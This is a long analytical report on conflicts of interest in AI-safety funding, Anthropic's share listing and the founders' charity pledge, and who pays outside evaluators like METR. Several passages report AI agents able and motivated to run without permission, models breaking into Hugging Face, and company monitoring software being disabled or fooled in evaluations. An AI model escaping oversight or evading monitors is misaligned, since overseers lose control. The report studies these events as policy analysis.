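Hubinger's warning fits neither reading well. If it was marketing, it is odd that, weeks before a planned stock-market listing, he said his employer had no plan for its central problem. If Anthropic muted its staff, it did so badly, since a team leader could post this and keep his job. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out in the same week. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe from loss of control at 10%. Most respondents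 did not work for a frontier company, so a desire to sell its products can't fully explain estimates like Hubinger's, though his covers only ten years and the survey set no time limit.

The two readings are less opposed than Mowshowitz suggests, because companies may welcome one kind of warning and discourage another. Anthropic benefits from the claim that the technology is dangerous and so careful people should build it, but not from the claim that it is dangerous and so nobody should be building it yet. Executives have made the first claim for years, while Coxon resigned to make something close to the second. The OpenAI exit agreements also fit this pattern, since they banned criticism of the company but not talk of extinction, which Altman had discussed himself.

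A better test would be what happens to employees who criticise their own company by name and want to stay. Hubinger's case is mildly encouraging, but he is senior, hard to replace and careful to say that Anthropic is trying. If a junior researcher could write that her company should stop its next training run, and still receive her shares and a normal promotion, the theory that staff mute their criticism would look much weaker.

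### Whether to take the job

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for these companies. Those in favor argue that the companies will build the models anyway, that safety researchers need access to those models, and that a company with many worried employees will behave better than one with none. Anthropic's founders made a similar argument for starting their own company when they left OpenAI.

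Staff seem to have some influence. A critic whose post appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking promises and weakening regulation, but also says the company is under strong pressure to appear true to its values because it wants to keep its staff loyal. That pressure exists only while people with those values work there and might leave.

Opponents answer that safety work can speed up the race. The best-known example is a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned with safety helped develop it while he was at OpenAI, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Both sides can cite the career of Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 and said the same week that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable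 level.

Working at a company may also change what a person believes. Coxon described "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This looks like Emerson's cost reduction, in which dependence changes people's values. An applicant who expects to be the critical voice inside a company may no longer want to be after three years.

How much an employee helps to speed up AI also depends on the job. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. A safety researcher who checks finished models for signs of deception contributes much less, although her results may help make the next product trustworthy enough to launch.

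Much of the dispute is about whether companies can replace researchers who turn down jobs. If one worried researcher refuses, the company will hire the next applicant and lose little, but it could not quickly replace hundreds who refused together. Each researcher can therefore truthfully say that somebody else would do the job, though this would not be true if they all refused. Similarly, each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little.

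Some employees have begun to organise. After Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers at different companies hold their employers to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Cassie Pritchard is trying to form a labour union centred on safety, according to Astral Codex Ten. Safety researchers at AI companies do not yet have associations like those of doctors and lawyers, which can discipline members and defend those who refuse an improper order. A researcher who refuses to work on a model therefore has to rely on her colleagues and her savings.

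## Anthropic's stock-market listing and the money for outside safety groups

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), raising about $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. No company had raised more in a first sale of shares. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will soon be rich enough to make large donations too. Some of that money will probably go to groups whose job is to criticise AI companies, so safety researchers who refuse to work for a frontier AI company may still depend on money made from one.

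### What the pledge is worth

Dario Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026. The following month, after investors had valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on Forbes's estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company.

The listing documents showed the founders' actual holdings. Each had about 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly 1.3% of the company counting all the shares it has promised to staff and others. The stakes were smaller than Forbes had estimated, but the company's value had quadrupled. At the offer price the pledge came to $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report.

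The table applies the 80% pledge to the 1.67 billion shares the founders kept after the sale. It then shows how much they would spend on AI safety each year at 1% of the pledge, compared with the $566 million that the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

| Share price | Value of the pledge | 1% of it a year | Multiple of 2025 safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade) | $149 billion | $1.5 billion | 2.6 |
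| $97.17 (first day's close) | $130 billion | $1.3 billion | 2.3 |
| $83 (offer price) | $111 billion | $1.1 billion | 2.0 |
| $16.60 (80% below the offer price) | $22 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.4 |

The 1% is only an illustration, because the founders have not said who will get the money or when. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders can fulfil them through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, or $5.6 billion on $112 billion, but sets no minimum for a donor-advised fund. The founders could therefore keep their promise in full while very little money reached any working charity for years.

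The founders will keep control of Anthropic even if they give away most of their shares, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes. Each founder keeps a say in how to use that share while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027, so outside groups may have to wait several months to find out how much, if anything, they will receive.

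### Why a group might go easy on a likely donor

The prospect of a donation can influence a group before it receives any money. Suppose a small campaign group thinks it has a 20% chance of a $10 million gift from Anthropic employees, and that publicly attacking the company would halve that chance. The attack would cost the group $1 million in expected donations, which may be more than it planned to spend on the campaign. Nobody at Anthropic needs to threaten the group or even know it exists. Staff who would like to work at Anthropic one day have a similar reason to avoid criticizing it publicly.

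Donors can produce the same bias just by giving to causes they believe in. An employee who thought Anthropic should stop building its models would probably have left or never joined, so the people with shares to give away are less likely to hold that view. Transformer quotes an EA Forum commenter who predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

The donors and the possible recipients also know each other. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote on LessWrong that many of his colleagues were "socially integrated into the AI safety community"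 and could become a major source of donations to non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. In the same post he argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. The position is defensible, but an Anthropic employee has an obvious interest in holding it.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees and was trying to be "gentle and slow and respectful" with people whom everyone would soon be asking for money. His charity pays for research on the welfare of wild animals, so being gentle with Anthropic does not conflict with its work. A group that thinks Anthropic is endangering the world would find it much harder to be gentle.

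Some campaigners believe the bias already affects funding decisions. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's main donors did invest early in Anthropic, but a funder could have other reasons to turn down PauseAI US. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander encouraged readers to join the wider PauseAI movement but called the American group "hostile and annoying".

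Jaan Tallinn's giving is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's theory. He too invested early in Anthropic, yet he wants to fund restrictions on AI that could cost the company money. One donor is not enough to predict what thousands of employees will do, but his case shows that owning the shares doesn't always determine which groups a donor will support.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a short text called "MisAnthropic Statement". It ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and its plans a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The National counted at least 80 prominent signatories at first. Six days later, *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories in total (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

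The signatories are an odd mixture. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Nate Soares, who had found the employees' letter in July too mild. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised xAI on safety. A rival has an interest in embarrassing Anthropic before its listing, so we should check the accusations one by one, though that interest doesn't make them false.

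The accusation that Anthropic weakened its own safety commitments is largely correct. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop developing a model if certain protections were missing, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would instead consider a delay if it was in the lead and thought continuing would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. That may be a good reason, but any company in a race could use it to justify never stopping.

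The charge that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" is harder to judge. In 2024 the company asked for changes to a Californian safety bill, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. A year later it backed SB 53. The Center thinks the company supports rules it already meets and resists those that would constrain it. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the company would revise that part. Mowshowitz includes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and says he found it inadequate.

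Anthropic also describes the danger differently to different audiences, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory. He said its leaders warn the public that AI able to improve itself could cause extinction, but tell investors that the same work is a "competitive advantage". The filing partly supports his account. Mint reports that it presents the use of each Claude model to build the next as a "virtuous cycle". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, and this one does warn that AI could behave unpredictably and outrun oversight. Still, it gives investors a much milder picture of the danger than Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

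### Who did not sign

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has criticised Anthropic, told Gizmodo that the text was too strong for him. Hendrycks told the same site that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign because they feared damaging their relationships or funding.

If this is true, the fear of offending a future donor is already limiting what safety groups say. But Hendrycks named none of the organisations, and he had an interest in making support for the statement look wider than the list of signatories. An organisation that disliked the text could also have said that it agreed but couldn't afford to sign, as a polite way to refuse. His account resembles what Egeland and Pelopidas heard from nuclear analysts, who were promised anonymity and had less reason to distort the truth. Hendrycks's account would be much easier to believe if even one organisation confirmed it.

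Other groups that rely on the same network of donors have criticised Anthropic by name. According to the summary of a Rob Wiblin article listed under 3 November in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had in the past month produced "a counterproductive AI bill, dubious firings, and fresh clauses gagging staff". Coefficient Giving helps to fund 80,000 Hours and is the main funder of Transformer, which reported Elmore's accusation against it and disclosed the funding in the same article.

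Anthropic did not immediately reply when The National asked about the statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, published a list of Anthropic's failings. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei conceded that some of the items were mistakes. He also listed decisions that he said had been costly for the company, such as holding back its most capable models from general release between February and June while it built safeguards against hacking. He said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not receive harsh criticism almost every day.

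When a chief executive says this in public, it becomes a little safer for others to criticise him. But, like the grantmakers who reassured Cremer, he cannot speak for every employee who will choose a charity next spring.

### Is Anthropic's leadership the "sole funder"?

In the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks went further, calling Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the "sole funder" of the field. The figures for 2025 don't support this. Coefficient Giving, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, supplied about 72% of the money on Manifund's list. Neither Anthropic nor any of its founders appears there by name. Even if all the money from the other listed funders had come from Anthropic's leaders, they would have provided only about 28%.

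The list leaves out private gifts, so Anthropic's founders and staff may already give more than it shows. Anthropic's leaders also have family and professional ties to Coefficient Giving through Karnofsky. But running a foundation, as Karnofsky once did, is different from funding its grants, and Hiscott and Hendrycks seem to have treated influence over a donor as the donor's money.

The claim is less far-fetched as a prediction. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, they would add about $1.1 billion to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from other funders in 2026, or 38% of the total. At 5% a year, their share would be about 75%, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's in 2025. The founders would have to spend heavily on AI safety to reach that share, but at least one of them plans to give to a federal savings scheme for American children, according to the US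 Treasury secretary. Since their student days, Jared Kaplan and Amodei have discussed which charities do the most good in general.

New donors may also let others choose their grants. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview offers similar help. Anthropic's employees would then be less involved in choosing which groups they fund, so a critic of the company might have a better chance of a grant. Delegating would also give more power to grantmakers who already direct most of the field's money.

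### When AI shares fall

In September 2026 Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told the news site Semafor that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the figure comes from a model and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. OpenAI may not list until 2027. The $40 billion also covers all charitable causes, and the total listed safety funding for 2025 would be only 1.4% of it.

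Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had made a similar estimate in May, of at least $37 billion a year. Both figures depend on what investors think AI companies are worth, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. By November, after a sharp fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.3 billion, more than twice what the listed safety funders gave in 2025.

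Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) quotes one who thought the chance was "not that low". This person had put the question to Claude and got an answer of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast, because one is a personal guess and the other came from a model made by one of the companies in question. Still, a 10% chance in each two-year period would mean a 41% chance of at least one such crash in a decade.

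The damage would depend on how many donors were exposed. Suppose Anthropic's founders add $1.1 billion a year to the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. If AI shares fell by 80% and only the founders and the OpenAI Foundation cut their giving by the same share, the total would drop from $2.96 billion to about $1.9 billion, roughly where it stands now. If every funder cut its giving by 80%, the total would be about $0.6 billion, close to the level of 2025. Groups that had hired staff on the larger budget would have to dismiss most of those staff. They could at least keep the money they had already received, since these fortunes, unlike Bankman-Fried's, do not come from fraud.

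Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot of money in AI. Tallinn has said the same about himself. In a LessWrong comment under *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he summarised his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and accepted that criticising him for it was fair.

There is a sensible case for his policy. If AI advances quickly, his fortune grows along with the danger, giving him more to spend when money is most useful. If AI disappoints, he has less money, but there is less to worry about. One of Chen's commenters similarly suggested that safety funding would be worth much less in a crash.

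The argument fails when share prices fall for some other reason. A price war or too much debt could ruin AI companies while their models stayed just as dangerous, and another company could buy the models cheaply. Shares would probably also fall if governments imposed the kind of slowdown that many safety groups want. A group paid from Anthropic shares would therefore probably make its donors poorer if it won a pause, which gives it a reason to prefer remedies that let the company keep growing.

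Donors could remove much of this conflict by selling their Anthropic shares. A foundation that held government bonds instead could keep paying researchers whatever happened to the company, including those who wanted to shut it down. The founders could sell without losing control, though a very large sale might lower the share price for other shareholders. In the listing, each founder sold about 1.4% of their shares.

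## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI models

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. Both are evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models or check a company's safety claims. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company's own account of such an incident, so an evaluator's report is useful only if readers believe the evaluator would have reported any bad news it found. Their trust depends partly on who pays the evaluator, and many of the donors most interested in the work own shares in AI companies.

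### METR and Redwood

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most capable AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral organisation should develop safety tests, and that she could criticise companies more effectively from outside.

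METR announced its first large sum, about $17 million, in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). This was its share of the $38 million that donors gave through the Audacious Project for joint work with RAND. A year later, METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million of new commitments in six months. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so this figure is not METR's income.

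METR names many of its donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Pew, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The British government's AI Security Institute has also supported it, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't say how much each donor gave.

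METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for assessing their risks. It has also tightened its rule on donations from their employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the EA Forum, Barnes described an earlier policy that allowed some donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier company employees or at their direction.

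Holden Karnofsky has remarked that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to possible reviewers. Transformer pointed out that the Anthropic policy whose development he led requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. METR no longer accepts donations directly from these employees, but they could still give to a pooled fund that later chose METR on its own. The rule on METR's donation page also doesn't mention people who have left a company and kept their shares.

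Redwood, which specialises in AI control, depends much more on one donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026). In September 2026, Stan described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, whose 2026 commitments to Redwood total about twice that. Coefficient Giving's main donors have a stake in Anthropic and none in OpenAI. This could raise the suspicion that a rival's shareholders paid for the investigation of OpenAI, though OpenAI invited Redwood in and could easily have known where its money came from.

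### The accusation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Two days later Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the growth of Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and so cannot assess Anthropic independently, and that the same money pays for journalism that frightens the public about AI. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the post after it had drawn nearly five million views, but did not check whether its claims were true.

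Forbes India documented Moskovitz's part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round of 2021 and the later transfer of his shares to a non-profit vehicle. The value of the shares is much less certain. Bass says it grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, but he is comparing an estimate with an upper limit. Forbes estimated $500 million in November 2025, and later said the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026. Dividing the earlier estimate by the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025 gives a stake of about 0.27%, which would be worth about $2.6 billion at May's valuation.

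Bass also says that the Good Ventures Foundation owns the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. Moskovitz supported the ownership claim, replying that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. The foundation's latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic, because it groups private investments under general headings. Even if we add the $7.7 billion stake to that figure, it makes up 43% of the total. The couple had about $11 billion more outside the foundation, so their giving could survive Anthropic's failure.

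Bass's argument is weakest on the grants. METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger answered that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traced the money more carefully and found some indirect support. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving financed. That is about 14% of the $71 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the $10 million to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven. Some of the money that Moskovitz gives to the Survival and Flourishing Fund may also reach METR.

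METR could settle most questions about its funding by publishing how much each funder gives. The research group Epoch AI shows how simple this is in *Funders*, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

The media part of the accusation has better support. Coefficient Giving's archive lists $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The center acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its money as of 2025, and says that donors do not control its reporting.

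Little evidence supports the last step in Bass's argument, that the money affects METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission, though they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Later in the year, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. These two exercises are about as close as METR's work comes to a like-for-like comparison, and METR published unwelcome findings about both companies.

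Bass could answer that alarming findings also suit METR, because fear of AI brings in donations. He would then be giving METR reasons both to reassure people about Anthropic and to frighten them about AI, so he could explain almost any report it publishes. A fairer test would be whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than Anthropic's rivals over many similar assessments, but METR has done too few to tell.

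Gyges makes a more modest case that is harder to dismiss. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models, and these may be worth millions of dollars. METR should not have to buy access to a model it is assessing, just as a bank examiner doesn't pay to look at a bank's books. But several companies also give METR free access for its other research, and METR could lose this subsidy by annoying them. METR discloses the practice. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably buy some of those tokens, or at least publish what they are worth.

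Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that some of those employees have desks in the building where it works. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

### The factories of Gujarat

The best experiment on whether payment affects a checker's honesty concerns air and water pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private auditor they chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

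The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and the researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from an independent agency then repeated a random sample of the readings without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

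Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that damages lungs. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every plant the auditors reported as over the limit really was, 52 of every 93 plants they passed were over it too. A report of compliance should therefore have lowered an official's estimate of the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%.

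Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported much more truthfully for the plants that did not pay them, so the difference can't have come from recruiting more honest people.

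The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool, random assignment and repeated readings each contributed to the improvement. It shows that a checker's arrangements with the company can make the results nearly worthless, and that changing those arrangements can fix much of the problem within two years.

### What would work for AI

A central pool would be easy to copy. Just 0.1% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its listing would be $81 million, more than METR's $71 million.

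Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same routine job, while METR has about 35 employees and only a handful of other groups can do comparable work. An AI company also has to trust the evaluator with valuable trade secrets. The company might accept a random choice from a short list of groups it had vetted, which would at least keep it from picking the most lenient one every time.

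Repeat measurements, which can check a chimney inspection, would only partly work for AI evaluations. A second evaluator can run the same test on the same version of a model, just as a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. But repeating a measurement can't check a judgement that the risk of losing control is low. An official could instead plant a known flaw in a model or its monitoring system, see which evaluators find it, and base part of their pay on the results. This would reward skill at finding the kinds of flaws the official had thought to plant.

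The regulator is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Plants there cut their emissions because a state body could punish them for a bad report, or even shut them down. They also had to meet a numerical limit. There is no comparable number for the danger of an AI model, so an evaluator who wants to please a company can choose the milder of two defensible descriptions without falsifying anything.

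### Four sources of money

If companies pay evaluators directly, funding grows with the industry and no donor can withdraw it on a whim. But the evaluators then have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat did. A draft American bill would partly create this system. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a federal agency would license auditors, and each frontier developer would have to retain one to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Licensing alone offers little protection, since Gujarat's regulator had approved its auditors too. The bill would be stronger if the agency also assigned auditors to developers.

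Philanthropy pays for most of the work now, which makes evaluators financially independent of the AI companies they evaluate but dependent on donors. Those donors may own shares in AI companies, as Moskovitz does, or lose interest in the field, as MacArthur did in nuclear weapons. Philanthropists with no AI investments are probably the funders with the fewest conflicts of interest available today, and METR seems to have several.

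A compulsory levy on all the companies, paid into a pool they don't control, is closest to what worked in Gujarat. American banking has a version of it. The federal office that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from fees it charges them, and a bank cannot refuse an examiner it dislikes. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to pay for the biology trial, also pools companies' money, but its members joined voluntarily and can leave.

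Governments could pay evaluators from general taxation. Britain already funds some of this work through its AI Security Institute, which tests models with its own staff. The institute's separate Alignment Project had raised £27 million with its partners when AISI announced the first 60 grants, but that money is for research rather than checks on particular companies. Public bodies may also be short of staff. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that the European AI Office has a legal mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. Founders Pledge donors have therefore paid for some of the tests the office needs, including $500,000 for work by FAR.AI on AI models that manipulate people. Governments also have interests of their own. American officials have reportedly discussed taking shares in the leading AI companies, which would give the state the same conflict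 of interest that Bass sees in Moskovitz.

The Gujarat evidence suggests that a levy is the best way to fund evaluators, but a levy requires a law. Until there is one, funding from several unconnected donors is better than funding from a single donor or company fees.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators combines these systems. METR's donors pay the salaries, while the company chooses the evaluators and gives them offices, laptops and access.

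Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly that something was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, and at the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio need the company's permission to publish.

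This is a large improvement on METR's early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had tested them under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

OpenAI's version is more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's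 pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Evaluators without ties are also hard to find. Goodfire, for example, is a private company, and Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't send its supervisors home, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic can still do so under the publication terms it announced a month later, but it would be riskier because METR could tell the public that it had been asked to leave. A less obvious danger is that METR will want the next agreement too, since its work depends on seeing models that nobody else outside the company can see.

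### Hiring from one another

METR needs people who understand how the companies train their models, and most such people work, or could work, at those companies. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with the companies directly for staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

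El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has also listed Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, formerly a leading researcher at Redwood. The evaluators, their funders and the companies therefore draw on much the same small group of people, even when no money passes between them.

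AI companies also recruit outside experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares this to the revolving door between regulators and industry, and notes that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times what a typical American professor earns. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has less reason to write that the company should stop training its next model, but still has a good reason to find technical flaws, because finding a hole in the company's monitoring shows the skill it wants to hire.

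American law limits conflicts of interest in banking by barring senior examiners from taking a paid job at a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the government. Evaluators could put a similar clause in their own contracts without waiting for a law, although it would make hiring harder for METR, which already can't find the researchers it needs.

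## Political pressure on how the risk is described, in Washington and London

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023. Their researchers don't depend on a donor or an AI company, but they have to study whatever the government of the day considers dangerous. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed which dangers they study.

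### Two institutes under new names

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Earlier remit | Every risk from bias and misinformation to loss of human control | The risks inherent in AI systems, and advice on reducing them |
| Kept | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control | Testing and advice, including on weapons and cyber-attacks |
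| Added or stressed | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | Foreign AI models, international competition, resisting foreign regulation |
| Dropped or not mentioned | Bias, freedom of speech | Bias, loss of control |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new British name at the Munich Security Conference. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal at its launch had ranged from bias to humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a new remit, under which the institute would concentrate on dangers with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

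In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute was changing focus because the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and because the change would bring it into line with what the public expected. Growing capabilities are a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking, but not to stop work on bias, which had not become less common. Kyle may also have had a foreign audience in mind. Three days before his announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

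Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. A critic quoted by UKAuthority feared the government would leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI fared much better. Kyle's letter ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute's Alignment Project now funds research on that danger. DSIT, the science department that ran the institute, still called the work "AI safety and security research" in its 2025–26 annual report, which put the number of models tested at more than 30. The word "security" favoured AI safety over AI ethics, although Kyle never mentioned the quarrel between them. It covers a model that breaks out of its test environment, which resembles an intruder, but not one that rejects too many job applicants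 from one ethnic group.

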